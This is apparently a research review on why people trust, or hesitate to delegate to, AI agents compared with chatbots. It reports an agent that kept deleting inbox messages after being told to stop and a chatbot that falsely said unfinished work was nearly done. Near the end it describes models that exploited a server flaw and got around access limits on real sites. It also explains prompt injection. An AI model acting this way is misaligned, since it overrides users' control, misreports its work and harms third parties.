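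It is less clear that friendliness contributes much to trust. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the most persuasive assistant was the neutral one that did not tailor its answers to the user, and neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed how much people relied on the assistant. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes earlier findings on warmth as mixed. They include a study by Takayanagi and colleagues in which users trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. The evidence for fluent explanation is stronger, but conversation in the Jones experiment also supplied arguments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of good arguments from that of good prose.

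When an agent works in the background, Ruth can't ask why it chose the 7 a.m. flight, hear a reason and object before it books. She only gets a notice that the flight is booked, which is much closer to the single line in the experiment than to a chat. She would probably trust the agent less as a result, even though she needs to trust it more because she can't check its choice before it takes effect. This prediction is based on research on chatbots, and none of these studies tested it on agents.

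A record of the agent's actions restores some of the chance to inspect them, but only afterwards, and such records can be long. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) suggests adding an overview of outcomes that stays visible and updates as the agent works.

### Why chatbot users put up with mistakes

Some people keep using a chatbot after it has failed them badly. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore. "Agency" here means a person's ability to shape their own life. Between April and July 2025, the researchers, some of whom work for Google, collected video diaries from the users and interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices.

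Participants most often said that chatbots had made them more capable. They got tasks done faster, thought more clearly, managed their emotions better or found it easier to deal with other people. A smaller number felt better able to handle complicated systems, such as support services for an autistic child. Those who felt such gains hardly changed their habits after a failure. One American business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It kept telling her the work was nearly finished, but ten hours before the meeting it had produced nothing. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, which she credited with helping her escape a religious cult. A medical student received an invented figure in some investment advice and noticed only after a long exchange. He was unbothered, saying his trust couldn't be broken because he had never had it in the first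 place.

Beacock and colleagues found that their participants relied on chatbots without trusting them much. They conclude that the usual theories, in which people trust a machine because it is reliable and use it because they trust it, no longer explain how people use chatbots. Participants weighed what the chatbot did for them against the harm its errors could do. One salesman said the risk was worth taking if errors were rare and had little impact, which is close to multiplying the probability of an error (*p*) by its impact (*c*).

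That conclusion goes further than the sample allows. The researchers recruited people who used a chatbot every day, so anyone who had given up after a bad mistake was unlikely to be among them. The interviews are good evidence that some heavy users tolerate serious errors, but they don't show how common such people are. People with unstable lives and little support tended to report the largest gains, while some confident people with settled lives reported none.

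The study offers no direct evidence about agents, which the researchers say were not widespread at the time. The business owner could forgive the chatbot partly because she found out in time and did the work herself. If the chatbot had been able to email the investors, they might have received an unfinished presentation.

An agent might also bring different benefits than a chatbot. A woman in Singapore said her colleagues noticed a change in how she spoke after she began using AI, but an agent that wrote and sent all her messages might not have taught her to speak differently. Another participant valued AI for saving her enough time to take two-hour lunches with her colleagues, and an agent could save her more. Users could therefore be more or less forgiving of agents than of chatbots.

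### Approving an agent's plan

An agent that asks for approval gives its user something to read before it acts, much as a chatbot does. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people use that chance to review. Its 248 participants worked with an agent that wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The agent exchanged currency, paid a credit card debt, booked a television repair, set alarms, booked flights and planned a trip to Japan. One group left everything to the agent, a second could edit its plans, a third could approve or correct each action, and a fourth could do both.

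Three of the six plans contained faults, but most people trusted the faulty plans anyway. In the two groups that saw the plans but could not edit them, 79 to 97 percent of people trusted each faulty plan. Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust match the plans' quality any better, and letting them approve each action did not help them judge the results.

The agent completed 54 percent of tasks correctly when left alone and 56 percent when people took part in both stages, but the effect of their involvement varied widely between tasks. For the trip to Japan, the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and letting people correct its actions raised the success rate from 6 to 23 percent. For setting alarms, the agent's plan was already correct, and the success rate fell from 95 to 75 percent when people could edit it. The group that left everything to the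 agent was the most confident, although nearly half of its tasks went wrong.

He and colleagues suggest that the faulty plans were convincing because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required. If so, people may approve a plan for the same reason they believe a chatbot's answer, because it is well written. Ruth, for example, could approve a tidy itinerary with the wrong date in it. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't compare well-written plans with clumsy ones.

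Unlike the interviews with chatbot users, this experiment involved a system that worked as an agent. It is reasonable evidence that people miss faults in an agent's plan, but much weaker evidence about how they feel when an agent spends their money, because participants risked only a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far behind current models. A better model would write fewer faulty plans, though the remaining faults might be harder to spot.

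### How beliefs about accuracy carry over

People who start using an agent have usually used a chatbot first, and they bring expectations with them. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how much people's expectations of an AI carry over from one task to another. Its 240 American participants used one AI assistant to detect grammar errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures. In each of the ten rounds per task, participants either answered for themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

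Participants' estimates carried over from one task to the next. If one person's final estimate was 10 points higher than another's, that person's first estimate for the next task was about 3 points higher, or about 4 in a simpler analysis. Biswas and colleagues regard this as a departure from rationality, since the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, because the same assistant did all three tasks, and doing well at one is some evidence of doing well at another. In this experiment the evidence was misleading because the assistant was excellent with pictures and poor at grammar.

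Participants also learned slowly within each task. The researchers compared them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In this setting, each new answer should change the belief by

(f − m)/(n + t),

where *f* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, *m* is the belief beforehand, *t* is the number of answers seen so far including this one, and *n* is the strength of the person's original opinion, expressed as the number of past answers it is worth. Suppose Ruth starts out 70 percent sure of an assistant and her opinion is worth nine answers. If its first answer is wrong, her belief should fall by 0.7/10, or 7 points, to 63 percent. Participants moved only about half as far as the rule requires, which would leave her at about 66 percent.

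Those participants at least saw the correct answer every time. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who received feedback followed a previously accurate AI 67 percent of the time and a previously inaccurate one 21 percent of the time. Without feedback, the AI's record made no reliable difference to how often students followed it. Feedback on an agent's work can be late or missing, so a user could trust the agent more than it deserves for a long time. If the agent sends a tactless email to Ruth's client and the client leaves, she may never find out that the email was the reason.

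The experiment by Biswas and colleagues tested an AI that answers questions. Participants who let the AI take over accepted its answer instead of their own, with a small bonus at stake, and the AI did nothing in the outside world. If beliefs carried over from chatting to acting at the same rate, a user whose confidence in a chatbot had risen by 30 points would expect about 9 points more accuracy from an agent from the same developer. Even then, the user might not let the agent act. Participants who expected the AI to be right let it take over more often, but those who were confident in their own ability did so less often, even when their opinion of the AI was the same.

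## Discomfort with actions the user did not approve

People sometimes object to what an agent did even when it did the job well. Much of the evidence comes from a study in which Pochampally and colleagues observed 20 computer science students using OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer and can send email, write files and run commands. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything comparable. The researchers supplied invented documents and a test email account, so the students had nothing of their own to lose.

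### The OpenClaw study

Every student gave the agent the same five tasks in the same order. The agent looked for a tuition deadline in a folder of mixed documents, wrote and sent an email asking a professor for clarification, compared three internship offers, planned a two-day schedule, and identified which file was the final version of an assignment. After each task, the students gave seven ratings from 1 to 5. The average ratings were as follows.

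| Rating | Find deadline | Send email | Compare offers | Plan schedule | Check files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 4.80 | 3.70 | 4.70 | 4.30 | 4.80 |
| Trust | 3.90 | 3.10 | 3.95 | 3.85 | 3.80 |
| Usefulness | 4.30 | 3.45 | 4.35 | 4.05 | 4.25 |
| Understanding beforehand what it would do | 4.00 | 3.20 | 3.50 | 3.75 | 3.70 |
| Supervision required | 2.05 | 2.60 | 2.10 | 2.15 | 2.35 |
| Wish for it to ask first | 2.85 | 4.65 | 2.50 | 2.55 | 2.40 |
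| Wish to check the result | 3.45 | 3.80 | 3.65 | 3.15 | 3.35 |

The students trusted the agent least with the email, and their wish for it to ask first was near the top of the scale. The researchers had classified the file check as the highest-stakes task because a mistake could lead a student to submit the wrong version for a grade. Yet the students trusted the agent with the file check about as much as with the schedule, and it was the task where they cared least about being asked first.

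The sample was only twenty people, but they wanted to be asked about the email more than about any other task, by margins too large to be a fluke. They also trusted the agent reliably less with the email than with three of the other tasks, but not reliably less than with the schedule.

Afterwards, 18 of the 20 students called OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot, and 14 called it more capable. None ruled out using it, though nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks.

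### Regret without an error

Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction to the email *delegation regret*. The user understands what the agent did and accepts that it was done competently, but regrets that the agent acted without separate approval. They distinguish this from two reactions researchers already knew about. A *trust violation* follows from wrong or harmful output. *Automation surprise*, which Sarter and Woods described in airline cockpits, is confusion about what a machine did or why, even when it acted correctly.

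Suppose an architect asks her agent to email a client that she can visit on Thursday. If the email says Friday, she is annoyed by the error, which a more accurate agent would have avoided. If the email is correct but the agent has also moved a call with her engineer, for a good reason she can't work out, she is surprised, and an explanation would help. If the agent sends exactly the message she requested but she still wishes it had shown her the text first, she feels delegation regret, which neither accuracy nor an explanation would have prevented.

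The study is weaker evidence for the idea than its averages suggest. The email got the worst scores on all seven ratings, including success. Some students evidently thought it was mediocre, so part of their lost trust may be disappointment with the email itself. A better test would include only students who gave the email the top rating. If they wanted the agent to ask first as much as the other students did, the email's quality would not explain that preference.

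The agent also probably did not exceed its instructions. The written scenario was to draft and send an email, and one student acknowledged having told OpenClaw to send it. That student still wanted a chance to review the text, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". The researchers describe the agent as acting beyond what users would have authorized, but this student had authorized it to send the email. Many people would feel the same about a human assistant. Someone who asks a colleague to "write to the professor and send it" may be taken aback when the colleague does so within a minute.

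All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. These numbers may overstate their discomfort, because the question asked them to name the most confusing or risky part of the task, so even a contented student had to name something. None of the seven ratings directly measured regret, and a student could want the agent to ask in future without much regretting that it had sent this email.

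Some of what the researchers count as delegation regret looks more like surprise. While planning the schedule, OpenClaw saved a file to the student's folder, which startled eight of the 20 students. One complained that the agent had created the file and "failed to mention" it. Telling the students about the file would probably have been enough, but a message saying "I have sent your email" would not have satisfied those who wanted to read the email first.

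### Irreversibility and visibility to others

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the email caused so much unease because nobody could unsend it and because another person would read it. They acknowledge that they can't separate these two causes from each other or from other differences between the tasks. The comparison with the file check is especially hard to interpret because, although the researchers labelled both tasks irreversible, the agent in the file check only pointed to a file, which the student would still have had to submit. The email was the only task in which the agent did something to the outside world. The students may have been reacting to whether the agent acted or only advised, which would also explain why high stakes made so little difference. Everyone also did the email task second, so it was the first time they saw OpenClaw do something they couldn't undo.

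Changing one feature of a scenario at a time shows more clearly what bothers people. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) uses pairs of scenarios meant to differ only in whether the user had requested the action, how much was at stake, whether the action could be undone, or whether other people would see the result. In one pair, the agent proposes the same calendar change both times, but the user has asked it to move a meeting to 3 p.m. in one version and only to look for conflicts and report back in the other. Three computer science students judged what the agent should do. They cast 81 percent of their votes for going ahead when the user had requested the action, compared with 53 percent when the user had requested something narrower. The majority still favoured going ahead in eight of the 12 unrequested cases.

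Three students are too few to represent the public, but their votes suggest that an action can be acceptable even if nobody asked for it. The ten AI models in the same tests were much stricter, taking unrequested actions at least 78 percentage points less often than requested ones. But whether other people would see the result made little difference to most models' decisions. If users care about visibility as much as the OpenClaw study suggests, agents built on such models will often fail to ask when their users want them to.

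People's reactions to unrequested actions also vary a great deal from one action to the next. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. It took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond anything the user had requested. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action, and 30 of them let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. For each of the other five, either 11 or 12 people said yes:

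- buying $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages

People seem to have considered what they could lose from each action and who would learn what about them. The airport already knows about the flight, but a public post may tell burglars that the house is empty. A simple rule about irreversibility or visibility doesn't fit these results. Almost everyone allowed the phone call, even though it can't be taken back and a stranger hears it, while about two-thirds refused to allow reading private messages, which changes nothing and which no other person sees happen. The money and the messages were imaginary, so the ranking of the actions is more informative than the exact percentages.

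There is stronger evidence that irreversibility matters to people who use agents at work. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered the questions about permissions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69 percent said they were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant it other permissions, and 67 percent were reluctant when a request didn't fit the task they had given. By contrast, 98 percent were more likely to grant read-only access. One interviewee, who had seen an agent ask to delete the entire C drive, relies on backups to recover from mistakes and prefers to carry out justified deletions personally.

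Irreversibility appears to trigger discomfort, though how much depends on what could be lost. The evidence that visibility does too comes mostly from one email task and one public post, both of which also differ from the alternatives in other ways.

### Help that nobody requested

An agent can make people uncomfortable just by offering to help, before it has changed anything. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) tested this in two experiments with full-time workers in the United States. In the first, 761 people imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked for help, and others that a message had popped up offering it. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. In the second, 571 people read about an AI add-on for PowerPoint that helped on request, offered help and waited for an answer, or told them it had drafted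 the presentation without being asked.

Participants then rated how much the helper threatened their sense of competence, for example by making them question it, and how willing they were to accept the help.

| Experiment and helper | How the help came | Threat | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, colleague | Requested | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| First, colleague | Offered unasked | 2.83 | 5.46 |
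| First, ChatGPT | Requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| First, ChatGPT | Offered unasked | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| Second, AI add-on | Requested | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| Second, AI add-on | Offered unasked | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| Second, AI add-on | Done unasked | 2.84 | 5.08 |

People found unrequested help more threatening than requested help in every comparison, but the difference was much smaller when the help came from an AI. Whether the help was requested accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in threat when the helper was a colleague and less than 1 percent when it was ChatGPT. In the second experiment, the way the help came accounted for about 2 percent of the variation. The difference was smaller for ChatGPT partly because people found its help more threatening than a colleague's even when they had asked for it.

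Harari and Amir attribute the pattern to *threat to the self*. People like to see themselves as capable and independent, particularly at work. Help they asked for fits that self-image because they chose it. Unrequested help can imply that they weren't coping, and they protect their self-image by turning it down or thinking less of the helper.

The figures allow a rough estimate of how much this mechanism could explain. In the second experiment, an unrequested offer raised threat by 0.46 points, and each extra point of threat went with a fall of 0.47 points in willingness to accept. Multiplying the two gives

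0.46 × 0.47 ≈ 0.22,

compared with a total fall in willingness of 0.50. Threat would therefore explain a little under half of the effect. Even that much is uncertain, because people reported threat and willingness in the same questionnaire. Someone who simply found the pop-up annoying might have given it bad marks on both.

One result seems to contradict the OpenClaw study. The add-on that went ahead bothered people no more than the one that waited for an answer, and slightly less on average, whereas it should have bothered them more if they mainly minded an AI acting without their approval. However, it had only attached a draft, which the user could ignore and no client had seen, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would react to an assistant that sends the presentation to the client. It does suggest that asking "Would you like me to proceed?" won't remove all the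 discomfort, since some of it comes from the offer.

The choice of task also matters here. Colleagues judge people by work like client presentations, so an agent that acts unasked on one probably feels more threatening than an agent that does the same with a travel booking. Ruth might resent an agent that redrew her staircase without being asked but be delighted with one that found her a cheaper hotel.

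### Reasons for wanting to be asked

People who say an agent should ask first may want to catch its mistakes, tell it preferences it doesn't know about, or make the decision themselves. Surveys and ratings don't separate these reasons. A student who gave the email a 5 for "ask first" could have had any or all of them in mind.

The most familiar reason for wanting to approve an agent's actions is to catch mistakes, and 13 of the 20 students named accuracy as a concern before the OpenClaw sessions began. Asking for approval only helps if the agent waits for an answer. Yan describes an incident, apparently the one involving Summer Yue of Meta, in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and kept going when she told it to stop. The user also has to notice the mistake, and most participants in the experiment by He and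 colleagues trusted faulty plans they were shown.

An agent may also carry out a task without mistakes and still not do what the person would have chosen. For example, OpenClaw couldn't have known what context the student might have wanted to add or leave out after seeing the draft.

An agent may be unable to learn such preferences in advance because people may not have settled them. In another of Yan's groups, 35 people set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and opening private information. For each, they could let the assistant go ahead, forbid it or have it ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Earlier, they had answered questions about specific examples, such as an assistant reading their private messages to fill in details. When the assistant later asked permission for something a participant had said it should never do, participants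 said yes 24 out of 56 times.

Yan couldn't tell whether these participants reconsidered once they saw the particular case or clicked "allow" without much thought. If they reconsidered, the assistant couldn't have learned what they wanted from any record of their earlier opinions.

The remaining reason is that people may value making a decision for its own sake, even when someone else would decide just as well. This is hard to show, because a person who keeps a decision may expect to decide better than someone else would. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated these two motives in an experiment. Each participant had the right to make a choice that affected their own earnings and another participant's, and could hand that right over to the other participant. They stated how hard the other person would have to work on the choice before they would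 give it up. At that level of effort, keeping the choice and handing it over should have been equally attractive.

Each option also amounted to a lottery, with known chances of known payments. In the second part of the experiment, participants valued these same lotteries with no choice attached. Someone who cared only about the payments would have valued both equally. A participant who valued the lottery from keeping the choice at $10 and the one from handing it over at $12, for example, would have been willing to give up $2 to decide. A large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them.

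In that experiment, the alternative was to let another person decide. Participants may have disliked being in someone else's hands, or enjoyed having power over someone, and neither feeling applies in quite the same way to software. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, instead tested whether people would pay to control their own payoff in a simple choice task. Participants paid for control more often than was good for their earnings. Overconfidence didn't explain this, because the researchers had accounted for how good participants thought they were at the task. Participants also seemed to know that they were losing money.

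In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) let the same people delegate decisions to an AI and, separately, to a human. Participants delegated less than they should have in both cases, even after learning that the AI and the human each performed better than they did. They were more willing to delegate to the AI. This suggests that reluctance to delegate isn't mainly distrust of machines and may reflect a general wish to decide for oneself. It isn't proof, since some participants may not have believed what they were told about the AI's performance.

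These experiments probably overstate how much Ruth would mind, because their participants gave up the whole choice, whereas she has picked the destination, the day and the budget before her agent starts. People also don't want to make every small decision. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that constant approval requests cancelled out the time the agent was supposed to save.

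### If the agent made no errors

The reasons can be combined in one rough calculation. As before, let *p* be the chance of an error, *c* its cost and *d* the chance that the user catches it. Let *q* be the chance that a correct action isn't what the user would have chosen, and *m* what she loses when that happens. Finally, let *v* be the value she places on deciding, and *k* the cost of the interruption. If she always recognizes a choice she dislikes, she gains from being asked when

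pdc + qm + v > k.

In the earlier example of an agent that makes a $200 error in 2 percent of tasks, catching nine errors in ten saves Ruth an average of $3.60 per task. If there is also a 5 percent chance that the agent picks a flight she would have rejected, at a loss to her of $20, being asked is worth another $1. Suppose she would also pay 20 cents for the pleasure of deciding, and that answering takes a minute of her time, worth 50 cents. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the balance shifts as the agent improves.

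| Agent | Value of being asked | Cost of being asked | Should it ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes errors and doesn't fully know her tastes | $4.80 | $0.50 | Yes |
| Makes no errors but doesn't fully know her tastes | $1.20 | $0.50 | Yes |
| Makes no errors and knows her tastes perfectly | $0.20 | $0.50 | No |

If an agent made no errors, the first reason would disappear. Whether the second would remain depends on what counts as an error. If a tester counts any valid flight within the budget as correct, an agent could have a perfect record and still need to ask whether Ruth minds leaving at 7 a.m. If an error means anything the user would have rejected, an agent that made no errors would never disappoint her, but it would have to know her preferences better than some of Yan's participants seemed to know their own.

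Deciding for oneself has value under either definition, since that value doesn't depend on how well the agent would do. For many routine actions it is probably too small to justify an interruption, but for others it could outweigh everything else. If a client's husband dies, Ruth may want to write the condolence letter herself, however good the agent's version would be.

Unrequested help would probably still threaten users' sense of self if agents were more accurate, and the accuracy could make the threat worse. Harari and Amir cite research by Diebel and colleagues in which unrequested AI support lowered people's confidence in their own competence, particularly when the AI seemed knowledgeable. Users can easily dismiss a clumsy suggestion, but if an agent rewrites Ruth's proposal unasked and the new version is plainly better, she has more reason to wonder what her clients are paying her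 for, even though she has less reason to worry about mistakes.

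## Discomfort about data, loyalty and responsibility

To book a trip for Ruth, the architect, an agent needs access to her inbox, calendar and payment card, which a chatbot answering questions about the same flights does not. The agent usually keeps that access after she comes home. This can make people uneasy even if the agent has made no mistakes and done nothing without approval. Doubts about whose interests the agent really serves, and who would be responsible if it went wrong, can have the same effect.

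### Access to accounts

A thief with Ruth's chatbot password can read her old conversations, but one who controls her agent can read her clients' emails, write to them in her name and spend her money. The thief may not need a password, because agents read emails and web pages as they work. An attacker can hide instructions in that text, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from Ruth. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

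Connecting accounts to one agent can make the risk grow faster than the number of accounts. Let *n* be the number of accounts, *a* the yearly chance that an attacker gets in through any one of them, and *L* the loss from each account the attacker reaches. If the accounts are separate, the expected yearly loss is *naL*. If the agent connects them, so that a break-in through one reaches them all, the chance of a break-in is still about *na*, but the loss is now *nL*. The expected loss is therefore about

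na × nL = n²aL.

If Ruth has four accounts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a break-in each year and $500 to lose (all invented numbers), she should expect to lose $2 a year if the accounts are separate and about $8 if the agent connects them. The $8 figure is close to the worst case because it assumes that an attacker who gets into one account can take the money from all four. If the agent can read her calendar but needs her approval to use her card, an attacker who gets in through the calendar can do much less.

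An agent's error rate on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how easily an attacker could manipulate it, because attackers look for the unusual messages that fool it. The agent could book 999 out of 1,000 trips correctly and still obey every hidden instruction it encountered. Developers can train agents to resist such tricks, so better AI should help, but testers would have to measure that resistance separately.

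People may also dislike an agent's access to their information, even if no attacker ever gets in. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on the norms of the setting it came from. If a client emails Ruth about his divorce to explain a missed deadline, he expects her to know about it, but he may not expect the company that runs her agent to hold a copy. He never agreed to that, and the problem can arise even when the agent handles his email correctly.

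### What predicted willingness to delegate

The best evidence on whether such worries put people off delegating is a survey that Wheeler and colleagues ran from April to July 2026. Each of the 289 respondents judged one randomly chosen task from each of nine areas of life, which gave 2,601 judgements. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do, from none (0) to all of it (4), if it could do it completely. Respondents also rated two privacy worries: that others would get their data, and that the AI would infer sensitive things about them. The two ratings were so similar that the researchers averaged them.

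The averages for six of the areas show that privacy concern and reluctance to delegate don't always go together.

| Area of life | Privacy concern (1–5) | How much the AI should do (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 3.32 | 1.51 |
| Personal finance | 3.32 | 2.07 |
| Physical health | 3.16 | 1.95 |
| Work | 3.09 | 1.96 |
| Creative work | 2.46 | 1.93 |
| Learning | 2.34 | 2.26 |

Respondents worried equally about privacy in mental health and in finance, but wanted the AI to do much more in finance. They worried far less about privacy in creative work than in physical health, yet wanted about the same amount of help with both. They were also divided on finance, wanting the AI to do everything in 17 percent of judgements and nothing in 19 percent.

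The researchers then fitted a statistical model that estimates how much each factor matters when the others stay the same. Its main results were as follows.

| Difference between two judgements | Difference in how much the AI should do |
|---|---|
| One point more trust in the agent | +0.47 |
| One point more willingness to let the AI lead a joint effort | +0.20 |
| Respondent has already used AI for this task | +0.16 |
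| One point more expected savings | +0.07 |
| One point more privacy concern | 0.00 |
| One point more worry about losing fulfilment | −0.08 |

The estimate for privacy concern is fairly precise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to +0.04, so the sample was big enough to detect a large effect. But the model also adjusts for trust in the agent, and people who worry about their data may trust the agent less for that reason. If so, the estimate for trust includes the effect of privacy concern, which then appears to have no effect of its own.

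Suppose each extra point of privacy concern lowered trust by 0.3 points. That number is made up, but the 0.003 and 0.473 below are the model's own estimates for privacy and trust. The total effect of privacy concern would be

0.003 − 0.3 × 0.473 ≈ −0.14,

which is nearly twice the effect of worry about fulfilment. The model would still show a zero for privacy. Something similar seems to happen with smart-home devices. Wheeler and colleagues cite research by Klobas, McGill and Wang in which perceived security risk made people less likely to adopt them, but did so indirectly, through their attitudes to the devices.

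The choice of respondents may also hide part of the effect. All of them had used AI before, so the sample excluded anyone who had avoided it entirely because of privacy worries. Most had a positive view of AI (62 percent), and more than half used a language model at least daily. People who do use AI may worry about privacy but be resigned to losing it. In interviews by Zhang and colleagues, which the same paper cites, chatbot users accepted the loss of privacy as a "fair game" in return for a useful service.

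Fulfilment is different because it has little to do with the agent's trustworthiness. Respondents rated how much they would worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could fully perform the activity. Someone may trust an agent to write a good birthday poem for her daughter and still want to write it herself, so adjusting for trust doesn't remove her objection. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people value taking part in some activities independently of the result.

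That seems right, though a point of worry about fulfilment matters only about a sixth as much as a point of trust. The survey also can't show whether the worry came before the dislike of automation, and some people who already disliked automation may have expressed that as worry about fulfilment. Even so, fewer errors probably wouldn't weaken this objection, because the question assumed an AI that could do the whole job.

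### Is privacy the main barrier?

Reports on AI shopping often treat privacy as a main reason people hold back. Russell's article on the Quad survey, for example, mentions privacy concerns in its title. TechRadar's *Would you let AI make purchases for you?* covers a survey of US shoppers by Omnisend, which sells marketing software to online shops. In that survey, 58 percent were concerned about how AI handles their data, and 66 percent would not let AI buy things for them even if it got them better deals.

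TechRadar gives the two figures separately, so they don't show how much privacy worries contribute to shoppers' refusal, if at all. A worry can be very common without affecting what people do. If two-thirds of the worried shoppers refused and two-thirds of the unworried ones did too, removing the worry might not win anyone over.

The 45-scenario survey weakens the case that privacy is a barrier quite separate from trust. It doesn't show that companies can ignore privacy, because careless handling of data could destroy trust. It also had no questions about theft. A respondent who feared that a criminal would empty her bank account had no obvious way to express that fear in the questions about data sharing and inference, though it might have lowered her trust rating.

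Privacy concern made no clear difference to whether respondents would pay for a one-time service, but among those who would, each extra point of concern went with an offer about 8 percent higher. This may be because people worry most about privacy in tasks that matter to them, and will pay more for help with those. If so, simply comparing worried and unworried people could make privacy look less important than it is.

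An experiment would reveal more than another opinion poll about whether privacy concerns keep people from using agents. Researchers could offer people the same agent for the same task and tell a randomly chosen half that it deletes their data right after the task. If many more of that half accepted the offer, privacy concerns would be a substantial barrier to use, whether or not they reduced trust.

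### Whose interests an agent serves

An agent may choose a hotel because it pays a commission, even if the booking matches the user's city, dates and budget. Suppose Ruth's agent always chooses such a hotel over an equally good one that costs €8 less. Over 24 one-night trips a year, she loses €192. A tester who checked any one of those bookings would find nothing wrong, and Ruth would have to compare many of them to notice the pattern. A more capable agent wouldn't necessarily help, since it might also be better at working out the highest price she would accept.

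What the company gains from such choices depends on how it earns its money. Meta plans to take a percentage of purchases made through Muse. If that percentage is the same for every hotel, Meta has no reason to prefer one hotel to another at the same price, but it earns more when Ruth picks a more expensive one or buys something she would otherwise have done without. A flat subscription, like the one for Dots, avoids that conflict, but the company could still sell favourable treatment to shops.

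A loyal agent can still make a bad deal because it bargains badly. Wheeler and colleagues mention a trial in which Anthropic had an agent run a small shop for a month. It set some prices below cost, and people easily talked it into discounts. Wheeler and colleagues also cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which agents negotiated with each other, and consumers who relied on weaker models systematically lost out. An agent like that would cost Ruth money, but a better model should bargain better.

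There is little polling on whether shoppers suspect agents of working for someone else. In the Omnisend survey, 42 percent of respondents thought AI was mainly meant to increase sales rather than solve customers' problems. TechRadar attributes this fear to "most people", but 42 percent is not a majority. Many respondents may also have been thinking of a shop's own AI, such as its product recommendations, which shops do install to sell more. Their answers may therefore not reflect what they think of an agent of their own.

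Horizon Media, an advertising agency, asked more directly and found shoppers skeptical that AI agents act in their best interest, according to MediaPost's *Horizon* (2026). Both Horizon Media and Omnisend make money by helping brands reach shoppers, and agents that choose for shoppers could make their services less valuable. Their results are plausible, but it suits both companies to find that shoppers don't want agents to choose for them.

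Wheeler and colleagues asked respondents how far the agent in each scenario might put its provider's business goals ahead of the respondent's needs. But they did not list that question among the predictors in their main model, so the model doesn't show whether suspecting this makes people less willing to delegate.

The evidence that people distrust the companies is better. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 24 percent had some or a lot. In the Global Dialogues, too, far fewer people trusted AI companies than trusted their chatbots. It is easier to trust a product more than its maker when the product is a chatbot, which leaves the buying to its users. An agent with a payment card gives its maker many more chances to profit from users' choices, so distrust of the company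 may well matter more, though none of these polls tested that.

### Who answers for an action nobody approved

If Ruth approves a booking and it turns out badly, she at least knows who made the decision. If the agent books a flight for the wrong week without asking her, the airline can say it received a valid order and payment. The company that runs the agent can point to the permission Ruth gave. Ruth can reply that she gave the agent permission to book flights but didn't choose this one. All three have a reasonable case, and who pays will depend on contracts, card rules and consumer law.

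Explaining the mistake and paying for it are separate duties. A good record of the agent's actions might show Ruth exactly how the wrong date got into the booking without getting her money back, and an automatic refund might still leave her with no idea what to tell the client whose meeting she missed. Some people in the 45-scenario survey wanted evidence even when things went well. If an agent cancelled a subscription, one person wanted it to "show [them] proof that it did".

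Fewer errors would mean fewer such disputes, but a popular agent could still cause many. If 3 million people each had an agent make one purchase a week, and it got 1 in 10,000 wrong, 300 people a week would have a bad purchase to sort out. The low error rate would do little to reassure them if nobody accepted responsibility.

Shoppers may also blame a business that did nothing wrong. MediaPost reports that, in the Horizon study, a bad experience with an automated purchase put shoppers' loyalty to the brand at risk, which the agency calls a "trust tax". For example, a shoe shop could lose a customer because somebody else's agent ordered the wrong size.

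Sometimes an agent's actions affect people who have no connection with it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes several cases in which its Claude models acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. The models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

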